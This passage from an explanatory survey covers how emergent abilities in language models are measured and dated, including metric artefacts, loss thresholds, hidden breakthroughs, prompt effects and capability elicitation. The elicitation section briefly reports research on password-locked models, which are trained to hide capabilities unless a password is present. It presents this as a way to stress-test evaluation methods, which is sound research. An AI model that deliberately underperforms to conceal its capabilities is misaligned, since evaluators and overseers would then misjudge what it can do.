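Most later papers use the definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it, so extending the curve for the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. Wei, Tay and colleagues measured scale mainly in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

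"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes an arithmetic test from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. The test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did much better at 2 × 10²² FLOPs and 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump only at 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

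Another case is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes, which used around 5 × 10²³ FLOPs of training compute. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying one that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, which kept the usual left-to-right design, beat chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

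BIG-bench also came with a number for how abrupt a rise is, called breakthroughness. Put the models in order of size and call their scores y₁ to yₙ. Then

breakthroughness = s × (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

where s is +1 if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest score does, and −1 otherwise. The denominator is the typical step between neighbouring models, so a curve that is flat except for one large rise gets a high value. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 and a median step of 10, which gives 8.5. Four models on a straight line from 5% to 90% would get 3. A companion measure, linearity, uses the mean of the squared steps instead of the median and ranks these two curves the other way round, at 2.1 and 3. Zhao and colleagues used the two measures to pick out the abrupt and the steady seed in their counting experiment.

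Breakthroughness works badly on a single training run. For the two-weight network, with a checkpoint at every whole unit of time, breakthroughness is about 7 if the run stops at t = 6, when the score is 0.94. It is about 41 if the run continues to t = 10, and over 10,000 if it continues to t = 20. The network learned its task at the same time and speed in all three cases, but the extra checkpoints, at which almost nothing happens, bring the median step closer to zero. In a real run, noise would stop the median from shrinking so far, but then breakthroughness would depend on the noise.

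Later work also weakened the link between emergence and model size. Wei and colleagues listed 14 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM (62 billion parameters) beat chance but the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. The scale at which an ability appears therefore depends on the data and training method as well as the task. Researchers disagreed more sharply about whether the jumps were real.

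### How a pass rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many reported jumps came from the choice of score. The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, the paper writes the loss as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of p, the probability the model gives to the correct token. So p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

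Suppose a five-token answer is marked correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is p⁵. If the score is instead the number of wrong tokens, its average is 5(1 − p), which is linear in p.

| Chance that a token is right | Exact match on five tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
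| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The slope of p⁵ is 5p⁴, so a small gain in p adds about ten times as much to exact match at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.5. A plot of exact match alone shows a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, even though the model has been improving on every token throughout.

Answer length affects the date of apparent emergence as well as the shape of the curve. With a pass mark of 50%, a task with one-token answers passes when per-token accuracy, p, reaches 0.5. A task with five-token answers passes at 0.87, and one with twenty-token answers at 0.97. If p rose by one percentage point every 1,000 steps, the five-token task would appear to emerge about 37,000 steps after the one-token task, and the twenty-token task about 47,000 steps after.

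Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Under this score, performance improved steadily with model size.

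Small test sets make the flat stretch look flatter than it is. A test with N questions can't register an accuracy between zero and 1/N. A model that gets a quarter of its tokens right (p = 0.25) gets only about one five-token answer in a thousand right. On 100 questions it would score zero 91% of the time, and a researcher would need about 3,100 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, they found that every GPT-3 model, including the smallest, scored above chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

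Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most other models, so they analysed the published BIG-bench results. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed a possible emergent ability. In a separate list of hand-labelled cases, more than 92% appeared under two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the right option gets the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This count is weaker evidence than the arithmetic tests, because if most BIG-bench tasks use one of those two metrics, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if the metrics did not cause the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that anyone searching at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families will find some jumps by chance.

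They demonstrated this most directly by deliberately producing jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they defined "reconstruction ability" as the share of photographs whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, and this ability appeared abruptly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single characters, but seemed to acquire a sudden ability when success was redefined as getting several characters right in a row.

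These experiments show that a score can create a jump, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. Exact match can still be the right score, since someone who needs the sum of two numbers has no use for an answer with four correct digits out of five. It can date when the network starts giving perfect answers, but it can't show by itself that the network changed suddenly at that date.

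### Jumps that remain under a graded score

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the right answer improved among models of up to 27 billion parameters while the headline score stayed near chance, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. But on the three of these tasks that require written answers, the loss curve also bent at about the scale where the headline score began to rise sharply. Performance on three written-answer tasks also jumped under every metric BIG-bench provided, including several that give partial credit.

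Partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth score. BLEU, a common metric for translation, multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, so a zero in any of them can make the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a three-word output that matches the reference exactly but scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, BLEU also dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

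In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) question how Schaeffer and colleagues classified and plotted their results. They say the BIG-bench count treated a case as emergent only if its breakthroughness exceeded 100. Their example, a series of scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, gets only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. They suggest that values between 20 and 100 could also count, but this would still exclude their example, which suggests that the problem is the measure itself. With four models, the median is one of only three steps, so the value depends heavily on how much the scores change outside the jump.

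Berti and colleagues also object to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and the model writes 2724, the edit distance is only one token, though the answer is off by 7,000. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of the larger test sets on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more room than a rise from 1% to 10%. Both points are fair, but they concern a different question from whether small models make any progress. A logarithmic axis shows that progress well, and a linear axis is better for seeing when the model becomes useful.

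A continuous score can also distort the shape of a training curve. Taking logarithms can flatten a real acceleration, as it did for the output of the two-weight network, and raising p to the fifth power can create an apparent one.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give better evidence for real tipping points in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size or training steps. On eight of the twelve tests, performance improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems in each language, all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then improved.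 The results for all three sizes lay on the same curve.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, with two continuous measures, and the tipping point remained under both. The first measure was the probability of the correct option. The second was the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better.

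The Brier score (lower is better) can improve even when the model learns nothing about the questions. If four options are correct equally often, a model that always assigns 100% probability to option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that assigns 25% to every option scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. Switching from the first set of predictions to the second halves the score, although neither depends on the question. Du and colleagues therefore count only improvement below 0.75.

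Du and colleagues used the same reasoning to dispute Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that jumps in the LaMDA models disappeared when the Brier score replaced the multiple-choice grade. They argue that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the Brier score, so the smooth improvement among the smaller ones was not progress on the task. They had to guess how the published scores were scaled, so this argument is less secure than their own experiments.

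The probability of the right answer can also mislead on its own. A model that learns to write in the style of an exam gives higher probability to every option, right or wrong. Measuring whether the model can tell the right answer from the wrong ones requires comparing their probabilities.

Based on these results, Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Performance above chance is zero while the loss L is at or above a threshold η, and equals some function f(L) that grows as the loss falls below η. The older definition by model size is a special case. With a fixed amount of training text, larger models reach a lower loss, so there is some size at which the loss first drops below η.

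This definition suits the study of training better than the older one, because the loss also falls during a single run and a researcher can look up the checkpoint at which it crossed the threshold. But it doesn't require a jump. The function f can start from zero at the threshold, and on MMLU the models' accuracy did climb gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues found a point where improvement begins, which is good evidence for an onset but much weaker evidence for a sudden rise. The curve also has a different shape when accuracy is plotted against training steps instead of loss, because the loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later.

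The number 2.2 applies only to their setup. Loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens, so Du and colleagues warn against comparing values across models trained on different corpora. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on downstream tasks. Performance at chance on a multiple-choice exam may mean only that the model can't yet use the format, which is a reason to try other prompts.

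Other studies give mixed evidence. Berti and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies and found sharp transitions in how well the models learned the facts, which also appeared in the loss. The two clusters of runs that Zhao and colleagues found under a continuous loss are further evidence that pass rules don't explain everything. Sun and Wang, however, analysed thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. But their curves pool models from many families, so they would be smooth even if each family jumped at a different size.

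### How averaging can hide a jump

Exact match can make steady progress look sudden, while scores that average over the tokens of an answer, such as edit distance and the share of correct tokens, can make a sudden jump look gradual. Suppose an answer has five tokens. Four are easy, with a 99% chance each of being correct, and the fifth depends on a skill the network learns abruptly, which raises its chance from 10% to 90%. Exact match then rises from 10% to 86%, but the share of correct tokens rises only from 81% to 97%, which a researcher might mistake for the last stage of a gradual improvement. Exact match gives the better picture here because the assumption that all tokens are equally hard is false.

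Averaging over many skills has a stronger effect. Suppose a network learns ten skills, one unit of time apart, and each follows the S-shaped curve of the two-weight network. Each skill goes from 10% to 90% in 2.2 units and at its steepest gains 0.5 per unit. Through the middle of the run, the average of the ten rises by 0.1 per unit, and this rate varies by well under 1%. The average is so close to a straight line that you can't tell from it that ten abrupt events occurred.

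Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, suspected that the smooth loss curves of real networks hide many such events. One way to look for them is to plot each test token's loss separately and group the tokens whose losses fall at the same time. This can miss a skill if each token depends on several skills, so their method, POLCA, also splits each token's loss by the direction in which the parameters moved.

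POLCA estimates how much of the change in a token's loss between two checkpoints came from the parameters' movement along a given direction. It multiplies the distance moved by the slope of the token's loss in that direction, then adds a correction for curvature. Summing these estimates over training gives one curve per token per direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the training loss curved most strongly, discarded those along which the average loss did not fall, and grouped tokens with similar curves.

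The experiment used a three-layer transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Carrying a 1 from the previous column is a natural skill to look for, because only some digits of the answer need it. Grouping tokens by their plain loss separated the digit positions fairly well but never isolated carrying. The table also includes an older method, LCA, which divides the change in loss among individual parameters.

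| Basis for grouping tokens | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a breakthrough after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of each token | 51% | 0% |
| Change in the loss | 52% | 0% |
| LCA | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

By step 1,000 the overall loss had flattened, so Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough after that point hidden. They date it by finding where the curve f accelerates most, that is, the step t at which [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)] is largest, with Δ set to 100 steps. (For a rising score this is the start of the rise. To find the start of a fall in the loss, one has to reverse the sign.)

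The result for carrying is good evidence that a single loss curve can miss a skill. The 36% is harder to interpret because every curve, even a smooth or noisy one, has a point of greatest acceleration, so the formula returns a date whether or not anything abrupt happened. Comparing the highest shares also favours POLCA somewhat, because POLCA groups the tokens again for every direction and so takes its maximum over more groups.

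Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description, such as places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The curves for such groups along one direction changed suddenly, but the actual loss on the same tokens changed smoothly. The jump was therefore in the contribution from one direction of movement rather than in the network's performance on those tokens, which is closer to the parametric criterion than to the behavioural one.

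The loss fell for some groups and rose for others. Along one direction, for example, it fell for noun phrases that rename the preceding noun and rose for similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. Averaging over both would have cancelled part of the change.

Choosing a score because it shows a jump brings back the original problem, since the score itself may produce the jump. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They found a transition in word statistics, such as the number of correctly spelled words, that did not appear in the loss. They interpret this as a real reorganisation. But a word is correctly spelled only if all of its characters are right, so steady progress on single characters could produce a sharp rise in correct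 words, just as p⁵ rises sharply when p, the chance of getting one character right, rises steadily.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting scores

The following steps use three-digit addition as the example. Researchers should settle them before looking at the curves.

1. Choose the pass rule that fits the claim. If the claim is that the network can add, the rule is exact match. Its curve gives the date, whatever shape the other curves have.

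2. At every checkpoint, save the probability of each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the network writes the whole answer when it samples its output at random, and this holds even if the tokens are not independent. It also gets around the limit of 1/N, because a network with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success registers as 0.001 instead of zero. The product covers only one way of writing the answer, so the prompt has to fix the format.

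3. Add a graded score that compares the right answer with its rivals, such as the logit of the correct digit minus the highest logit among the wrong digits. Include one score that follows the hardest part of the answer. The largest loss on any token, which Zhao and colleagues used, does this without a pass mark.

4. Work out what each score would be for a network that knows nothing about the questions. For exact match on a four-digit answer this is close to zero, for a four-option exam it is 25%, and for the Brier score on that exam it is 0.75. Draw this value on the graph and ignore any improvement that has not yet reached it.

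5. Make the test large enough for the change in question. Near a pass mark of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and about 0.9 with 3,000.

6. Split the questions into groups that might need different skills, such as sums with and without a carry, and plot each digit position separately. If the groups come from the data, as they do with POLCA, find them on one half of the questions and check the dates on the other half.

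7. Plot each run by itself, with steps on a linear axis, and report how many steps each score took to cover the middle 80% of its rise. Unlike breakthroughness, this number barely changes if training continues after the network has learned the task. If the rise fits between two neighbouring checkpoints, the gap between them is only an upper limit on how long it took.

The curves can then support different claims, depending on how they compare.

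| Pass-or-fail score | Graded scores | What one can report |
|---|---|---|
| Rises sharply | Rise steadily over a much longer period | A date for passing, but no sudden change in the network's behaviour |
| Rises sharply | Rise sharply over the same steps | A date and a sudden change in behaviour |
| Stays at chance | Improve without getting past their chance value | No evidence yet that the network can do the task |
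| Rises steadily | Rise sharply for separate groups, at different times | Several sudden changes, with a date for each group |

Suppose exact-match accuracy on 3,000 sums passes 50% between steps 12,000 and 13,000 and stays above it, while the margin on the hardest digit has been rising steadily since step 5,000. It would be fair to report that the network acquired three-digit addition between steps 12,000 and 13,000, if every digit must be right, and that its performance on the hardest digit had been improving for at least 7,000 steps before that.

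## Checking whether the prompt hides a capability

A graded score can reveal progress that exact match misses, but every score depends on the prompt. A checkpoint that can add may still fail an addition test because it can't follow the instruction, or because it continues the prompt with another sum instead of an answer. The behavioural date then marks when the network could both add and handle the prompt, though the network may have been able to add much earlier.

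Psychologists have the same problem with infants, who look towards an object when somebody names it at six to nine months, well before they can say the word. A speaking test would therefore date their understanding too late. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in ten checkpoints of the language model OLMo 7B. They tested number puzzles by having the model write the missing digits, and then by comparing the probabilities it gave to a list of possible answers. They tested word prediction by asking the model in words what came next, and then by reading off the probability of the right word directly. In both cases, the second, less demanding test showed the ability earlier in training. A list of answers makes lucky guesses more likely, which could explain part of the gap on the puzzles but not the gap on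 word prediction, where both tests measured the probability of the same word.

### One fact asked in six ways

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts, such as the capital of France, across 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They asked the model for each fact in six formats. For each format, they dated emergence to the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieved at least a quarter of the facts.

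| Format | Training step |
|---|---|
| Complete the sentence | 70,000 |
| Fill in the blank | 70,000 |
| Open question | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 |
| Choose the wrong answer | 868,000 |
| True or false | After the main stage of pretraining |

The checkpoints were about 14,000 steps apart, so the first four dates are close together, but the last two are much later. The pass rule accounts for some of the delay. Elhelo and colleagues rescaled the probability of the right answer so that chance counted as 0 and certainty as 1, then required an average above 0.6. To pass, a model needed an average raw probability above 0.6 when completing a sentence, but above 0.8 when answering a true-or-false question.

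Elhelo and colleagues think the model fails in the harder formats because the network stores a fact partly separately for each format, rather than because those formats hide facts it had all along. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model had already learned a fact in one format and could handle a second format in general, but failed to retrieve the fact in that second format.

Elhelo and colleagues also searched finished models for small sets of attention heads and neurons tied to one fact in one format. In one model, disabling such a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and accuracy elsewhere by at most 8%. The search rewarded sets with exactly this pattern, so the result is better evidence that such sets exist than it is about how the network is organised. If they are right, though, "knowing the capital of France" is several capabilities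 that emerge at separate times, and the formats in which a model succeeds later in training may not be hiding a capability it already had.

### A hidden skill in an image generator

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a clearer case of a network that had a skill before ordinary prompts could bring it out. They trained a diffusion model, a network that makes a picture by gradually removing noise from random pixels. Its prompt was a list of numbers giving the size and colour of a circle. The training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles, 2,048 of each. They then asked the network for small blue circles, which it had never seen, and used separate classifiers to judge the size and colour of the results.

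Park and colleagues plotted each checkpoint in what they call concept space, with accuracy on colour along one axis and accuracy on size along the other. When size made more difference to the training pictures than colour did, requests for small blue circles first produced small red ones, and then the path turned sharply towards the corner where both colour and size are right. They call the amount by which a concept changes the picture its concept signal, and they found that the network learned concepts with a stronger signal sooner. They reproduced the paths with simple equations in which the target moves from the familiar combination to the correct one. But the time of that move is an input to the equations, so the equations don't explain the turn.

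Park and colleagues suspected that by the turn the network could already vary size and colour separately, even though its pictures were still wrong. They tested this on checkpoints from five runs, requesting small blue circles in three ways:

- The ordinary prompt gave the colour as 0.4 red, 0.4 green and 0.6 blue.
- A stronger prompt changed this to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, which doubled the excess of blue over the other two.
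- A linear edit left the prompt alone and added or subtracted the direction for a concept, such as blue, in the network's internal state.

With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps and others never did. Stronger prompts and linear edits worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, which is also when the path turned.

From this, Park and colleagues infer that the network first learns to combine size and colour freely, and then learns to connect ordinary prompts to that ability. They tested this further by inserting the prompt-processing part of the final checkpoint into earlier checkpoints. In runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, this transplant began to work at about the same training step as the edits.

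The evidence for two phases is fairly good, although stronger prompts could work sooner even without a hidden phase. The two-weight network has no hidden skill, and its response to the input just grows during training. Doubling the input doubles the output, which then passes 0.5 at t = 4.06 instead of 4.61. Doubling a colour prompt could likewise push a growing response past the classifier's boundary sooner. But this doesn't explain why stronger prompts, edits and transplants all start working at about the same step, or why some runs never respond to ordinary prompts. The evidence that the skill appears suddenly is weaker, because it is based on accuracy, and a graded measure of colour might have risen smoothly.

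The gap can be much wider than 2,000 steps. Park and colleagues also trained a model on photographs of celebrities and asked it for women with hats, a combination they had left out of training. Edits began to work at around 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed after 2 million. These are simple combinations of two attributes, and Park and colleagues say the result needs more testing on real data.

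### Eliciting a capability with further training

Stronger prompts and internal edits are forms of elicitation, which means drawing out a capability that the standard test does not show. Another form is finetuning, a brief period of further training on the task, which is worth trying when no prompt seems to work. For example, *Amuro and Char* (2024) reports tasks on which a model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining, no matter how many worked examples the prompt contained.

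Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, finetuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used four tests: MMLU, maths word problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and judgements of grammar (CoLA). Like Du and colleagues, they plotted performance against pretraining loss, and they described each curve as a flat line that bends upwards at some loss E:

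performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the checkpoint's loss, B is the level of the flat part and A is the slope after the bend. Finetuning moved the bend to a higher loss, and more finetuning data moved it further, so weaker checkpoints also rose above the flat part. The apparent onset in a single training run therefore depends on the amount of finetuning data.

Snell and colleagues fitted the shift with the law

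E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. To forecast when prompts alone would work, they extended the curve down to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. They fitted it only to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which were at or near chance without finetuning, and checked it against the larger models. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the real bend (a nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms).

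They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early they could forecast the bend. On MMLU, they succeeded using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the bend. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K result is a little uncertain because one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues forecast that LLaMA 2 models would start to solve problems from APPS, a hard programming test, at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. That loss corresponds to a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They had no LLaMA 2 model of that size to check the forecast against.

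*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports the same shift in a separate study of 56 models. Among those trained before November 2023, the bend on MMLU came at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs of pretraining compute. Finetuning those models on 64,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks lowered it to 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less. This supports the finding that finetuning moves the threshold, but it doesn't test the forecasting law.

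In the study, newer models beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU at equal compute. The gap almost vanished when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped listing the options and compared the probabilities the models gave each answer as a continuation of the question. This suggests that much of the older models' difficulty was with the multiple-choice format. With the usual format, the sharp rise on MMLU remained even under the Brier score, as Du and colleagues had also found. So a jump that remains under a different scoring method may still be largely due to the prompt.

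### Telling elicitation from teaching

Finetuning can also teach a network something it could not do before, so success may be only weak evidence about what the original checkpoint could do. Snell and colleagues leave open whether their finetuning revealed existing capabilities or sped up a change that was still to come. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), elicitation raises the probability of behaviours the model could already reach, whereas creation adds behaviours it could not reach. Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, so knowing which method was used isn't enough to tell elicitation from creation.

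"Reach" needs a limit, because a network that samples its answers will eventually produce almost anything. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that pretrained models can match their post-trained versions if both get enough attempts at a problem. But ten random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 94% of the time, so a model's success rate needs to be compared with that of random guessing over the same number of attempts.

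The most informative control is to repeat the procedure, with the same data and number of updates, on earlier checkpoints and on an untrained network. If 200 examples are enough for the checkpoint at step 20,000 to pass, but the checkpoint at step 5,000 stays at chance, the network must have acquired something useful between those steps. This could be the capability itself or a precursor, an internal structure that made the capability quick to learn.

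The untrained network matters because some elicitation methods are surprisingly powerful. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) kept transformers' middle layers at their random starting values and trained only the layers that encode the input and those that turn the final state into an output. With 1,024 numbers in each hidden state, these networks got 100% on addition, modular addition, looking up an item in a list and checking whether parentheses balance. With only 16, they got 27%, 1%, 8% and 87%, respectively.

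Zhong and Andreas conclude that wide random networks already contain these algorithms and need only a suitable encoding. A learned encoding can therefore get addition from a random network at step 0, so its success at step 20,000 would not show that pretraining had contributed anything. Testing on new cases doesn't remove this problem, because the modular addition score already came from sums left out of training. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can also make a fully random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, a standard method that predicts by averaging known answers, with more weight on nearby examples.

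Researchers can also limit how much the procedure can teach. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much it teaches in bits. The measure takes the network's loss on each finetuning example just before training on it, subtracts the final loss on a test set, and adds up the differences. Suppose two networks start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. If the first needs only five examples, its total is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. If the second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, its total is about 450 bits, which looks much more like teaching.

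Random labels give a total near zero because they contain nothing that helps with new questions. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer, because learning the format can cause rapid early progress. Still, a low total doesn't prove elicitation, since a simple skill may take few bits to teach. One can also limit the number of parameters that finetuning may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the improvement from full finetuning. So few parameters can't hold much new knowledge, though they could still adjust the answer format.

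Held-out tests are most useful when the finetuning data leave out the skill being tested. For three-digit addition, one could finetune only on sums without a carry and test on sums with one. If the network then carries correctly, and an untrained network given the same finetuning does not, the network probably learned to carry during pretraining and learned the format from the finetuning examples. A failure would be harder to interpret, because finetuning might have taught the network never to carry.

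Failing to elicit a capability is weak evidence that it is absent unless the method can find capabilities known to be present. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained language models to hide certain capabilities unless the prompt contained a password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover a capability fully without the password. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test in which finetuning worked best, worked examples in the prompt did reasonably well and edits to activations were ineffective. Such edits worked well in Park and colleagues' image generator, so a method that works on one kind of network may not work on another.

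### When only an internal edit reveals the capability

Park and colleagues count a capability as present if any method of prompting or editing produces the right output. They compare this to a bilingual person who normally speaks one language but still knows the other. The edit for "blue" doesn't contain a picture of a small blue circle, so the network itself must combine the colour with the size. Edits also failed before about step 6,000, which suggests that they depend on something the network learned. Counting capabilities that only edits reveal is also useful in practice, because anyone who has a model's weights can edit its activations. A developer who tests for a dangerous capability only with prompts may choose a checkpoint that already has it.

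However, the person making the edit supplies part of the solution. Park and colleagues knew which concept was missing and pushed the network towards it, which an ordinary user can't do. A large enough push can make almost any network pass some test. The two-weight network, for example, gives the correct output before training if its input is 10,000 times the normal size. Edits therefore need a size limit as well as the usual comparison with random edits. The hidden skill may also never become usable, as in the example of the women with hats.

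The disagreement is partly about which task one is dating. If a capability is a task with stated inputs, then drawing small blue circles from an ordinary prompt and drawing them with the help of an edit are different capabilities, and each can have its own date. The ordinary prompt is the right test for a claim about what users could do with a checkpoint. A safety test of a model whose weights will be public should also include edits and finetuning, with a stated budget of data and computing. *Latent Introspection* (2026) raises the possibility that language models have other capabilities that show up in their middle layers or output probabilities but not in their generated text, though it doesn't claim that this is common.

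A report should therefore give the elicitation method along with the date. For the celebrity photographs, it could record that from around step 500,000 the model produced images of women with hats when researchers edited its activations, but that ordinary prompts had not produced them by step 2 million.

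## Tracking the structure a network learns

Test scores, prompts and finetuning all date a capability from the network's outputs, whereas the parametric criterion uses its weights. In its simplest form, this criterion tracks a single number, such as the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) or the distance between two checkpoints (the norm of the change in the weights). Both are easy to compute because they don't require writing test questions or running the network.

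For the same reason, neither number is specific to one capability. If a network learns to add and to close brackets over the same 1,000 steps, there is only one distance for both. Memorising a list of answers can also move the weights just as far.

The distance also includes changes that leave every output the same, such as the rescaling in the two-weight network. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, is another such change, because the units have no natural order. Suppose a network has two hidden units that multiply their input. The first has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second has 0 and 3. The output is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2 times the input. Swapping the units gives the same output but moves the weights a distance of 4, which is more than their norm of 3.7.

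Training moves the weights in small steps, so two units are unlikely to swap positions between neighbouring checkpoints. Reordering is a bigger problem when comparing runs, because networks trained from different seeds can learn the same function with their units in different orders, leaving their weights far apart. Reordering units doesn't change the norm of the weights, though rescaling does.

Olsson and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing checkpoints through their outputs. They recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and plotted the checkpoints along the two directions in which these lists of losses varied most. This is a behavioural measure, so a researcher using the parametric criterion can instead require a change in a named structure, meaning a part of the network with a stated function and a test for its presence.

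### Induction heads

An induction head usually depends on a second head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the previous token to each token's residual stream. The induction head can then attend to a position whose previous token matches the current one. A single layer can't do this, because a head's attention score for a position depends only on the residual stream at that position and at the current token.

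To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues show the network a sequence of random tokens that repeats. When a token appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time. The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to that token, so a perfect head scores 1. If a block of 50 random tokens appears twice, a head that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far scores about 0.014 on the second copy.

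Real heads score anywhere between these values. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in the language model Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98. When induction heads count as formed therefore depends on the cutoff score and on whether one head or several must reach it.

That work used prefix matching alone, whereas Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but lowered that logit, so they were not induction heads.

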